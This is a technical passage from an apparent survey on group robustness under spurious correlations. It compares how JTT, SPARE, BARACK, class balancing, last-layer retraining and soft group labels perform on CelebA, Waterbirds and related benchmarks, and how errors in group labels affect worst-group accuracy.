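Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, asked which CelebA attribute the inferred groups follow most closely. They measured this with Cramér's V, the score that served above to compare the benchmarks. Let $n_{jk}$ be the number of examples in inferred group $j$ that have value $k$ of an attribute, and let $e_{jk}$ be the number one would expect if the two were independent, which is the row total times the column total divided by $n$. Then

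$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(\min(r,c)-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{j,k}\frac{(n_{jk}-e_{jk})^2}{e_{jk}},$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of inferred groups and attribute values.

For JTT, Yang and colleagues found a higher $V$ with hair colour than with gender. The counts in the table above agree, giving a $V$ of about 0.61 between JTT's error set and hair colour and only 0.12 between the error set and gender. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which looks for the split of the training data on which an ERM model behaves most differently and then trains with group DRO. EIIL probably resembles JTT because its split also tends to follow the ERM model's errors. When Yang and colleagues applied EIIL to a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ERM model had misclassified every image in one of the two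 inferred groups.

Their own method, SPARE (short for "separate early and resample"), had a higher $V$ with gender. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output. The number of clusters depends on the silhouette score, which compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one.
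3. Train the final model on batches that draw each example with a probability proportional to $1/m^{\lambda}$, where $m$ is the size of its cluster.

With $\lambda=1$, the clusters in a class have equal total probability, and a larger $\lambda$ favours the smaller clusters. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 or 3 when the silhouette score was below 0.9. On CelebA, they clustered after one epoch, using the last layer's inputs instead of its outputs.

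Like JTT, the method relies on a network learning the easy spurious attribute first. Yang and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer network, a spurious feature contributes more to the output early in training when its counts in the two classes differ more. Examples with and without the feature therefore soon have different outputs, even within a class. To choose the epoch for clustering, they compared the clusters with the true groups in the validation set and maximised the lowest recall of any group.

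SPARE's association with hair colour is low partly because it clusters each class separately, so hair colour can't cause a split, whereas JTT makes one error set from both classes. A high $V$ with gender doesn't guarantee that a method finds blond men. If a method separated all non-blond faces perfectly by gender but put every blond face with the women, its recall for blond men would be zero, but its $V$ with gender would still be 0.98 because non-blond faces are 85% of the data.

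Yang and colleagues also counted the minority examples that each method mistakes for majority ones. Their bar charts show fewer such mistakes for SPARE than for JTT or EIIL, but they report recall as numbers only for the ImageNet subset, where they measured how well each method finds the minority groups among insects and frogs. Many insect photographs show green leaves, and networks tend to mistake frogs on leaves for insects. The comparison includes GEORGE, an older method that clusters the representations of a fully trained ERM model.

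| Method | Minority recall | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | n/a | 80.8% |
| class balancing | n/a | 80.8% |
| EIIL | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| JTT | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.3% |

Among the four methods that infer groups, those with higher recall also have higher worst-group accuracy, but methods with recall of up to 85% do no better than ERM. SPARE had an advantage in this test, because the researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand after using SPARE to find which correlation to look for. The frog minority also seems to be tiny, since all its published accuracies are multiples of 1/26, so SPARE may have classified just three more of its photographs correctly than ERM did.

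On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| class balancing | 62.8% | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% | 94.6% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| group DRO (true groups) | 89.9% | 88.9% | 93.9% |

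The two methods that split CelebA mainly by hair colour gain about 34 points on the worst group and lose seven to nine points of average accuracy. SPARE gains another nine points on the worst group and loses less on average. Better groups may explain that difference, but SPARE also uses a different second step. On Waterbirds, the researchers tested the groups and the second step separately. JTT's upweighting reached 86.2% with SPARE's groups and 83.1% with its own error set. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups and 83.5% with EIIL's. Better groups added three or four points, and SPARE's sampling added another four or five.

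One row of the table contradicts the class-balance explanation. Class balancing did not help on CelebA in these experiments, scoring 46.1% against 47.7% for ERM. Other researchers got very different results with class balancing.

### Balancing the classes without inferring groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared JTT and group DRO with simple alternatives, including resampling and subsampling, that balance either the classes or the groups. Resampling draws training batches in which the classes or groups are equally frequent on average. For every method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels.

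| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| class resampling | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| group resampling | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
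| group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

Class resampling matches or beats JTT on every dataset, to within the margin of error, and it needs no first model or upweighting factor. JTT's CelebA result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. More surprisingly, the ERM baseline reaches 79.7% on CelebA, 32 points above the one that Liu and colleagues report, probably because the wider search found much better settings. The baseline's weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was 0.1. Only seven points now separate ERM from group DRO, so most of the gain attributed to the error set disappears.

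LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, isolated the effect of class balance in another way. They built on deep feature reweighting, which trains a network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The rationale is that an ERM model has already learned the features that define the class, but its last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. LaBonte and colleagues used half of each benchmark's validation set as held-out data and changed only how they sampled from it: as it was, with balanced classes, or with balanced groups. They fixed the hyperparameters of the class-balanced version in advance, so it used no true group labels.

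| Last layer retrained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out data as they are | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average over the four datasets, retraining with balanced classes reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of retraining with group labels, against 76% without class balancing. These percentages overstate the benefit because they compare accuracies rather than gains. Unbalanced ERM, trained on the same data with no retraining, would already score 77%. A better measure is the share of the gap between the first and last rows of the table that class balancing closes, which is 71% on CelebA, 94% on CivilComments and 2% on MultiNLI, where the classes are equal from the start. On Waterbirds it closes the whole gap, but only because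 the validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

When the researchers held out 5% of the Waterbirds training set instead, the advantage disappeared, and class-balanced retraining gave 72.4%, the same as ordinary ERM. On CelebA, the same procedure reached 74.1%, compared with 66.3% for class-balanced ERM and 44.1% for ERM without balancing.

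### Changing the share of blond men

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the group balance while keeping the classes equal. They began with a held-out set with equally sized groups, which on CelebA meant 92 images each. They then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. At the 25% setting, the set has 23 blond men and 161 blond women. They did the same with the worst groups of the other datasets.

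| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no balancing | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

In the 12.5% setting, about 6% of the blond people are men, nearly the same as in the original CelebA data, so this setting shows the effect of balancing the classes without changing the gender ratio. Worst-group accuracy rises from 44.1% to 72.0%, which is 28 of the 45 points available. The other 17 points come from raising the men's share of the blond images from 6% to half, and a method can only gain them by identifying blond men in some way.

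Accuracy on CivilComments hardly changes with the group ratio. It varies by less than one point across ratios from 2.5% to 100%, with standard deviations of about five points. The ratio matters much more on Waterbirds, where retraining with equal classes but few birds on the wrong background does worse than ERM. The smallest ratios are unreliable because they leave fewer than ten images of the worst groups, but even at 25% the accuracy is only about one point above ERM.

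In a second experiment in the same paper, LaBonte and colleagues tested whether selecting likely minority examples helps. They finetuned the last layer on 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples with balanced classes. They compared choosing examples at random with choosing those that a model got most wrong, or those on which two versions of a model disagreed most. They tuned the set size and the learning rate using true validation groups.

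On CelebA, random examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the four selection rules gave between 80.4% and 85.7%. The share of blond men in the selected sets ranged from 2% to 25%, but worst-group accuracy did not follow the same trend. On CivilComments, random selection gave 80.5%, better than any of the rules. Choosing the model's worst mistakes gave only 62.7%, although half of them came from the worst group. The last layer could not learn these examples, and the model still got more than 99% of them wrong after finetuning. Selection helped most on MultiNLI, where random examples gave 65.0% and the rules gave 68.7% to 73.3%.

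### When class balancing fails

Class balancing without retraining the last layer gave worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 46.1%, 66.3% and 82.9% in three different papers. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, their 2024 follow-up, LaBonte and colleagues compared subsampling, resampling and upweighting the rare class in the loss. They found that the result depends on the balancing method and the length of training.

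Resampling and upweighting worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but during long training worst-group accuracy collapsed to no better than without class balancing. The researchers think the network overfits the minority group in the rare class, such as the blond men, because it sees those few examples so often. Idrissi and colleagues avoided this by using true group labels to choose when to stop training. Long training could plausibly also explain the 46.1% that Yang and colleagues reported.

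Subsampling doesn't repeat examples, but its effect depends on whether the minority group belongs to the rare class or the common one. On CelebA, blond men belong to the rare class, so subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and discards only non-blond faces, which raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, one minority group, landbirds on water, belongs to the common class. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 in that group, and worst-group accuracy falls.

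LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, discarding part of the larger class and then resampling to balance what remained. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 81.1% with a class ratio of 2:1 before resampling, and on CivilComments, at 77.6% with a ratio of 3:1. Plain subsampling remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. Selecting the method by worst-*class* accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to these same choices on all three datasets.

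A simulation in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also suggests that moderate imbalance can be better than exact balance. It used medical images with 100 examples in the rare class, and made the hospital that supplied the images a spurious attribute. Adding examples of the common class at first raised average accuracy over the groups, because the network learned better features, but when the common class was 30 times as large as the rare class, the imbalance did more harm than good.

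In the 2023 experiments, class-balanced retraining on held-out data beat class-balanced ERM even when both had the same group proportions. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attributed much of this gap to the baseline. The earlier ERM models used resampling, which had made them worse on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining only reversed that effect. When Hill and colleagues kept the classes equal and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, retraining gave significant gains over ERM only if the held-out set had a better group balance than the training set. Without class balancing, retraining on data with the original group proportions brought no improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

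Hill and colleagues describe class balancing as implicit group balancing. This weakens the contrast between the two explanations, because class balancing on CelebA more than triples the share of blond men without anyone having to identify them. Even so, they remain far below a quarter of the data. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a method for spurious correlations, starts from a class-balanced version of CelebA and still treats blond men as a clear minority.

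### How much is left for group recovery

The next table splits the gains into the part that comes from class balancing and the part that appears only with true group labels. For Idrissi and colleagues, the first part is the gain from ERM to class resampling, and the second is the further gain from class resampling to the best of their three methods that use group labels. For the 2023 retraining experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, the parts are the differences between the three ways of sampling the held-out data.

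| Benchmark | Idrissi: class balance | Idrissi: group labels | LaBonte: class balance | LaBonte: group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | +6.2 | +4.5 | +22.8 | +1.4 |
| CelebA | +3.2 | +4.0 | +31.8 | +13.3 |
| Waterbirds | +0.6 | +3.0 | +4.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiNLI | +0.4 | +10.0 | +0.1 | +6.1 |

On CivilComments, using true group labels improves on class balancing by one to five points, which fits Liu and colleagues' caveat about this dataset. JTT's error set is nearly identical to the toxic class, and JTT and class resampling differ by only 0.3 points in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, so JTT's success on this dataset is not evidence that it recovers groups.

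On CelebA, a gain of 4 to 13 points remains over the class-balanced baseline, depending on how well the researchers tuned that baseline. JTT's error set contains almost all the blond men, which may explain some of its gain. But in the 2023 experiments, class balancing alone produced gains of 22 to 32 points over unbalanced baselines, close to JTT's 34, and it beat JTT after equal tuning. SPARE's 90.3% is better evidence for group recovery because it exceeds every class-balanced result here by at least seven points.

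Group recovery can help most on Waterbirds. The zero in the last column reflects the validation set's balanced backgrounds, and class balancing didn't help with held-out data from the training set. In the experiment that varied the group ratio, the whole improvement from 72.4% to 90.4% depended on having more birds on the wrong background. JTT's reweighting has a similar effect, even though its error set has low precision. The size of the gain is less certain, because Idrissi and colleagues' well-tuned ERM model was within four points of their best method.

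On MultiNLI, class balancing can't explain any gain because the three classes are already equal. True group labels add six to ten points, with the largest gain from group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic when the spurious attribute occurs in only a small part of the data, because it sacrifices too many other examples, while group DRO can adjust the weights more gently. JTT gained nothing over ERM in their comparison, so its error set achieved none of the improvement that true group labels make possible on MultiNLI.

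## BARACK: corrupting true group labels on purpose

JTT, SPARE and group DRO use different groups and train on them in different ways, and on CelebA part of the gain comes from balancing the classes. A cleaner test would start from the true group labels, make a known share of them wrong and keep the training step fixed. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment close to this. In most of its tests, group DRO did about as well with an algorithm's guesses as with true labels corrupted at random to the same degree.

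### A group classifier trained on a few labels

BARACK is a method for datasets where only a few examples have true group labels. It has two stages:

1. Train a group classifier on the examples with known groups. The classifier also receives each example's class label, so it only has to choose among the groups of that class.
2. Use the classifier to label the rest of the training set, keep the true labels where they exist, and train the final model with group DRO.

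Sohoni and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets without a clear spurious attribute, U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10, where the groups are kinds of object within a class. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the groups are the ten digits. In U-CIFAR10, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the groups are ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The researchers made one group rare in each of these two datasets by keeping only 5% of the eights (234 images) and 5% of the airplanes (204 images). The other groups have about 4,000 to 5,400 images each.

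The table shows the results with 32 labelled training examples per group. "Recognition" is the group classifier's recall for a group.

| | U-MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, worst group | 87.7% | 91.5% | 85.9% | 67.9% |
| Recognition, average | 94.6% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 83.5% |
| *Final worst-group accuracy:* | | | | |
| ERM | 93.4% | 60.6% | 39.7% | 88.4% |
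| group DRO on the labelled examples only | 85.4% | 86.9% | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| BARACK | 96.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| group DRO with all true labels | 98.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |

On U-CIFAR10, the group classifier misses almost a third of the airplanes, yet BARACK closes 71% of the gap between ERM and group DRO with all true group labels. The labelled examples alone can't explain this, since group DRO trained only on them scores no better than ERM.

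The inferred airplane group probably also has low precision. Sohoni and colleagues report only recall, but the training set has 11,964 other vehicles. If the classifier misclassified 5% of them as airplanes, fewer than one in five images in the inferred group would show an airplane.

Waterbirds is a weaker test because, with 32 labels per group, more than half of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their true labels, and training on the labelled examples alone gives 86.9% worst-group accuracy.

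### The same confusion matrix with random errors

To find out why such inaccurate groups work so well, Sohoni and colleagues built a second set of wrong labels. They flipped true labels at random until the result had the same confusion matrix as BARACK's group classifier. If the classifier had mistaken 20 airplanes for ships, they would relabel 20 random airplanes as ships. They then trained with group DRO on these labels, using the hyperparameters of the matching BARACK model.

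This is a strong control because precision, recall, enrichment and ARI depend only on the confusion matrix. The two sets of labels therefore have identical scores and differ only in which examples are wrong. If final accuracy differs by more than chance, none of these scores can explain the difference.

For most datasets and numbers of labels, the two versions reached similar worst-group accuracy. BARACK was often slightly ahead, possibly because the hyperparameters were chosen for it. The exception was U-MNIST with few labelled examples, where BARACK did worse than random flipping, though the gap shrank with more labels. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that the classifier's errors are mostly "sufficiently random" not to harm the final model much.

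On CelebA, BARACK's worst-group accuracy is 5.5 points below that of group DRO with all true labels. Randomly flipping true labels to produce the same confusion matrix would lower accuracy by about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless.

### Why random errors are mild

Let $z$ be an example's true group, $\tilde z$ its inferred group, and $L_k(\theta)$ the average loss of the model on true group $k$. Suppose that the errors are random in the sense that, within a true group, the inferred label has nothing to do with the loss. The average loss on inferred group $g$ is then

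$$\tilde L_g(\theta)=\sum_k \Pr(z=k\mid\tilde z=g)\,L_k(\theta).$$

This is a mixture of the true groups' losses, weighted by their shares of the inferred group. The weight on $L_g$ is the precision. The proof of Corollary 3 in *BARACK* starts from the same idea.

The earlier base-rate example, where a group classifier was right 90% of the time, shows how this affects group DRO. Of the 156 images the classifier inferred to be waterbirds on land, 50 were correct. Another 6 waterbirds on land were among the 957 images it inferred to be waterbirds on water. Suppose the model's average loss is 1.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on waterbirds on water. The inferred groups then have average losses of about 0.39 and 0.11. The difference is smaller than the true one, but the inferred land group still has the higher loss, so group DRO raises its weight.

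In general, if $p$ is the precision of the inferred land group and $p'$ is the share of waterbirds on land in the inferred water group, then

$$\tilde L_{\text{land}}-\tilde L_{\text{water}}=(p-p')\,(L_{\text{land}}-L_{\text{water}}).$$

As long as $p$ is larger than $p'$, the inferred losses are equal only when the true losses are equal. A precision of 32% shrinks the difference in loss to about a third of its true size without changing its sign.

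Precision still limits how much weight the rare group can receive. If group DRO gives the inferred land group a share $\lambda$ of the weight on waterbirds, the true waterbirds on land receive $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)p'$, which in the example lies between 0.6% and 32%. Ordinary training gives them 5%. If equalising the losses requires giving them, say, 20%, group DRO can find the same solution as with true labels by choosing a larger $\lambda$. If it requires 40%, group DRO can't reach that solution, although it can still improve on ordinary training. Precision puts the same upper limit on the rare group's share in JTT.

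Corollary 3 says that with random errors, BARACK's worst-group loss should be no higher than ERM's, apart from sampling error. The proof rewrites the loss on an inferred group as a blend of the true group's loss and the average loss over all data:

$$\tilde L_g(\theta)=(1-a)\,L_g(\theta)+a\,L_{\text{avg}}(\theta).$$

If $a$ is the same for every group, training on the inferred groups minimises a blend of the worst-group loss and the average loss. The resulting model can't have a higher worst-group loss than the ERM model. ERM minimises the average loss, so a model with a higher worst-group loss would also have a higher blended loss than ERM. However, the blend formula requires the false positives to have the same mix of groups as the rest of the data. In BARACK they come only from the same class, so the formula is at best approximate.

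The mixture also helps to explain why much better group guesses may improve worst-group accuracy only a little. With only 8 labelled examples per group on U-CIFAR10, the group classifier correctly classified 42.9% of its worst group, and final worst-group accuracy was 90.4%. Sohoni and colleagues then trained the group classifier with FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also learns from unlabelled images by requiring the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. This raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy to 83.7%, but final worst-group accuracy only to 94.0%. Once the rare group is concentrated enough in one inferred group for group DRO to upweight it, classifying more of its examples correctly helps less.

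The 3.6-point gain from FixMatch closed over half of the remaining gap to group DRO with all true labels, which reaches 97.0%. But how well a classifier recognises groups is a poor guide to small differences in final accuracy. The ordinary group classifier with 32 labels per group recognised only 67.9% of its worst group, yet it led to a final accuracy of 94.5%, half a point above the FixMatch version. One possible reason is that the 32-label version also had four times as many validation labels for choosing the final model.

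### When errors depend on difficulty

The mixture formula fails if the group classifier tends to miss the examples on which the final model has a high loss. Suppose it misses 16 of the 56 waterbirds on land and makes no false positives, so that precision is 100% and recall is 71%. As before, the average losses are 1.0 on land and 0.1 on water. But now let the losses vary within the land group, with 16 hard images at 3.0 and 40 easy ones at 0.2. The inferred losses depend on which 16 images the classifier misses:

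| Images missed | Loss on inferred "land" | Loss on inferred "water" |
|---|---|---|
| 16 at random (on average) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| the 16 hardest | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both rows have the same confusion matrix and the same true loss of 1.0 on waterbirds on land. But in the second row, the inferred groups have almost the same loss as each other, because the hard images are mixed in with more than a thousand easy ones. Group DRO therefore gives the hard images little extra weight.

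Sohoni and colleagues probably saw this effect when they repeated the procedure without giving the group classifier the class label. On U-CIFAR10, recognition of the worst group fell by only 1 to 5 points, but final worst-group accuracy fell by 8 to 11. BARACK had scored between 90.4% and 95.2% with different numbers of labels, so this drop puts it below ERM's 88.4% in every case. If Corollary 3 is even roughly right, random errors shouldn't lower accuracy this much.

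The likely reason is that the classifier's errors could now cross between classes. With the class label, it might mistake an airplane for a ship, which has little to do with telling vehicles from animals, but without the label it might mistake an airplane for a bird. An airplane that looks like a bird is also hard for the final model, and the error moves it from a rare group into one with about 4,000 images. Both errors lower recall by the same amount. Sohoni and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that knowing the class cuts the number of candidate groups from ten to five.

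On most of the other datasets, removing the class label also sharply reduced recognition, by up to 20 points, and final accuracy often fell by 10 points or more. The lower recognition can explain much of that loss, so U-CIFAR10 is more informative.

It is less clear why BARACK did worse than random flips on U-MNIST. Perhaps a badly written eight is hard both to recognise as an eight and to classify as 5 or above, in which case BARACK's group label errors would depend on how hard an image is to classify. But U-CIFAR10 has a similar structure, and BARACK did no worse than random flips there.

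Errors can also do harm by putting too many hard examples into one group. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) shows an extreme case with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The researchers flipped 20% of the class labels in one of the large groups. The model was too simple to fit the wrong labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest, and group DRO ended up training only on it, giving the clean minority group no weight. An inferred group that collected mislabelled examples could have the same effect, even if they made up a small share of the dataset.

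JTT's error set is designed to capture hard examples, which hurts when those examples are mislabelled. In tests on Waterbirds and CelebA with added label noise, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) finds that JTT mainly upweights the mislabelled points. The paper proposes upweighting only groups that a simple function of the features can describe. This still allows groups defined by background, but excludes randomly mislabelled images because they have nothing simple in common. The method did much better than JTT on the noisy data, and both did reasonably well on clean data.

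*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* adds a harder test that corrupts class labels only in the minority groups, at rates of up to 60%. Unlike uniform noise, which raises the loss in every group, this noise changes how the groups' losses compare.

### A guarantee for any kind of error

*BARACK* also gives a guarantee that doesn't assume random errors. Let $r$ be an upper limit on the group classifier's error rate in every group, $q$ the rarest group's share of the data, and $n$ the number of training examples. Theorem 1 says that, with high probability,

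$$L_{\text{worst}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;L^*_{\text{worst}}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the final model, $L_{\text{worst}}$ is its expected loss on the worst true group, and $L^*_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest value that any model of the same type could reach. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first depends only on the quality of the groups. It has $q$ in the denominator because of the base rate.

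The proof gives the constant. If no single loss exceeds $B$, the loss on an inferred group and the loss on the corresponding true group differ by at most

$$3B\,\min\!\left\{\frac{r}{q(1-r)},\,1\right\}.$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so $q=0.012$. With a group classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, $r=0.1$ and the fraction is 9.3. The minimum is therefore 1, and the bound is $3B$. The theorem guarantees nothing at these realistic values, because all losses lie between 0 and $B$ and two average losses can never differ by more than $B$.

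The proof doubles this difference to get from the inferred losses to the final model, so the bound becomes informative only when $r$ is below about 0.2%, or fewer than one error per 500 images in every group. BARACK's classifier was wrong on 8.5% of the images in its worst Waterbirds group. On U-CIFAR10, where $r$ is about 0.32 and $q$ is 0.0056, the ratio $r/q$ is 57.

The bound is so weak because it has to cover every possible pattern of errors, including a classifier that misses exactly the hardest examples. It therefore doesn't show how much harm typical errors do. The same problem affects a second comparison in the paper. In the experiments, BARACK beat group DRO trained on the group-labelled examples alone, on all four datasets and with every number of labels, even though BARACK has the weaker guarantee. With $m$ group-labelled examples, the bound on excess loss is of order $1/(q\sqrt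 m)$ for BARACK and $1/\sqrt{qm}$ for group DRO.

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) proposes Worst-off DRO, which minimises the loss under the worst assignment of examples to groups that agrees with the known group frequencies, rather than guessing the missing labels. This protects against errors that depend on difficulty, but the worst assignment may be far more harmful than the true one. Sohoni and colleagues say its worst-group accuracy is better than ERM's but substantially lower than that of methods that estimate the labels.

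### Soft group labels

Some wrong labels are unavoidable because the image is ambiguous. For example, a Waterbirds background may show both a lake and a forest. *BARACK* includes a result for such cases, which assumes that the group classifier outputs the correct probability of each group for each example and that the inferred label is drawn at random from those probabilities. Many labels will be wrong, but each inferred group will have exactly the same distribution of images and classes as the corresponding true group. With enough data, group DRO would therefore have the same objective with these labels as with the true ones, even if precision and recall were low.

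Instead of drawing one label, one can use the probabilities themselves. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this with a method called PG-DRO. If the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$ is $Q_{ig}$, the method minimises

$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i}Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

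Here $C$ is a tuning constant that puts extra emphasis on small groups. An image with a 60% chance of showing a land background has weight 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. If every $Q_{ig}$ is 0 or 1, the method is group DRO with this adjustment for group size.

Soft labels address a weakness of hard ones. If a classifier gives many members of a rare group a 40% chance of belonging to it, hard labelling puts them all in the larger group, while soft labelling keeps 40% of their weight in the rare group.

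Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft labels on worst-group accuracy, using the same type of group classifier for both:

| Group labels used to train the group classifier | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| none | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

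Soft labels add between one and three points. With the whole validation set, they do about as well as group DRO with true labels for the whole training set (90.7% and 88.7%). Each CelebA difference alone is weak evidence because the worst test group is so small, but soft labels do better in all six comparisons. When Ghosal and Li used a semi-supervised group classifier, soft labels added at most two points and made no difference in one CelebA comparison.

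The effect was larger in a simulation where the group classifier was often unsure about minority examples. The data had 4,000 points, 95% of them in the majority groups, and Ghosal and Li trained the group classifier on 100 labelled points. Final worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with hard labels and 90.8% with soft ones. Converting the classifier's predictions to hard labels discarded information that the second training step could have used, and the hard labels' recall or precision wouldn't reveal that loss.

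### Random noise with fixed weights

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, seem at first to contradict Sohoni and colleagues. They flipped the spurious-attribute labels of randomly chosen examples in half of the validation set, then retrained the network's last layer on that half. They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's size under the noisy labels, so that every noisy group had equal total weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last row is for a version that ignores groups and only balances the classes.

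| Attributes flipped | CelebA | MultiNLI | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.1% | 74.3% | 90.9% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 82.4% | 66.2% | 91.0% | 80.9% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 90.9% | 80.7% |
| class balancing only | 73.9% | 65.1% | 91.4% | 81.5% |

On MultiNLI, flipping 10% of the attributes removes nearly all the benefit of the group labels. The same amount of flipping lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about four points. Flipping has no effect on Waterbirds, where the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, or on CivilComments, where class balancing alone does as well as true group labels.

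Stromberg and colleagues derived how much weight a minority group really gets. They assumed two equal classes, each with a minority group that makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data. If a fraction $p$ of the attributes is wrong, the minority group appears to have the share

$$\pi_0^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right),$$

and after the inferred groups have been balanced, the true minority group has the share

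$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}}+\frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0^{(p)}\right)}.$$

The first term is a quarter of the inferred minority group's precision, and the second is a small contribution from minority members assigned to the inferred majority group. For a minority group with 1% of the data, perfect labels give a share of 25%. Flipping 5% of the attributes reduces it to 7.0%, flipping 10% to 3.9%, and flipping 20% to 2.0%. The noise has no effect if the minority groups already have a quarter of the data each, as they nearly do within each class of the Waterbirds validation set.

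So precision matters a great deal when the inferred group sizes fix the weights. Group DRO can instead keep raising the weight of an inferred group while its loss is the highest, and JTT can use a larger upweighting factor. Stromberg and colleagues' own method likewise upweights the errors of a strongly regularised model by a factor chosen on clean validation data. It reaches 83.5% on CelebA, which is higher than group balancing reaches with only 5% of the attributes wrong.

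The two papers also agree better than they seem. BARACK's group classifier was wrong on about 10% of CelebA, and its final accuracy was 5.5 points below the result with true labels. With 10% random noise, accuracy fell by 3.7 points in Stromberg and colleagues' experiments. Both drops are small compared with the gap between ERM and group DRO on CelebA. Stromberg and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model with symmetric groups, that worst-group accuracy under random noise falls smoothly towards the ERM level and reaches it only when half of the attributes are wrong. This matches the prediction of Corollary 3 that random errors can cancel the benefit of group labels but shouldn't make the model worse than ERM.

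*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline in a different task, compressing a dataset into a few synthetic examples while keeping error rates similar across groups. In one test, the difference in error rates between groups rose from 15.7% with correct group labels to 38.5% with 50% noise in those labels. The method still consistently gave fairer results than compression that ignored the groups.

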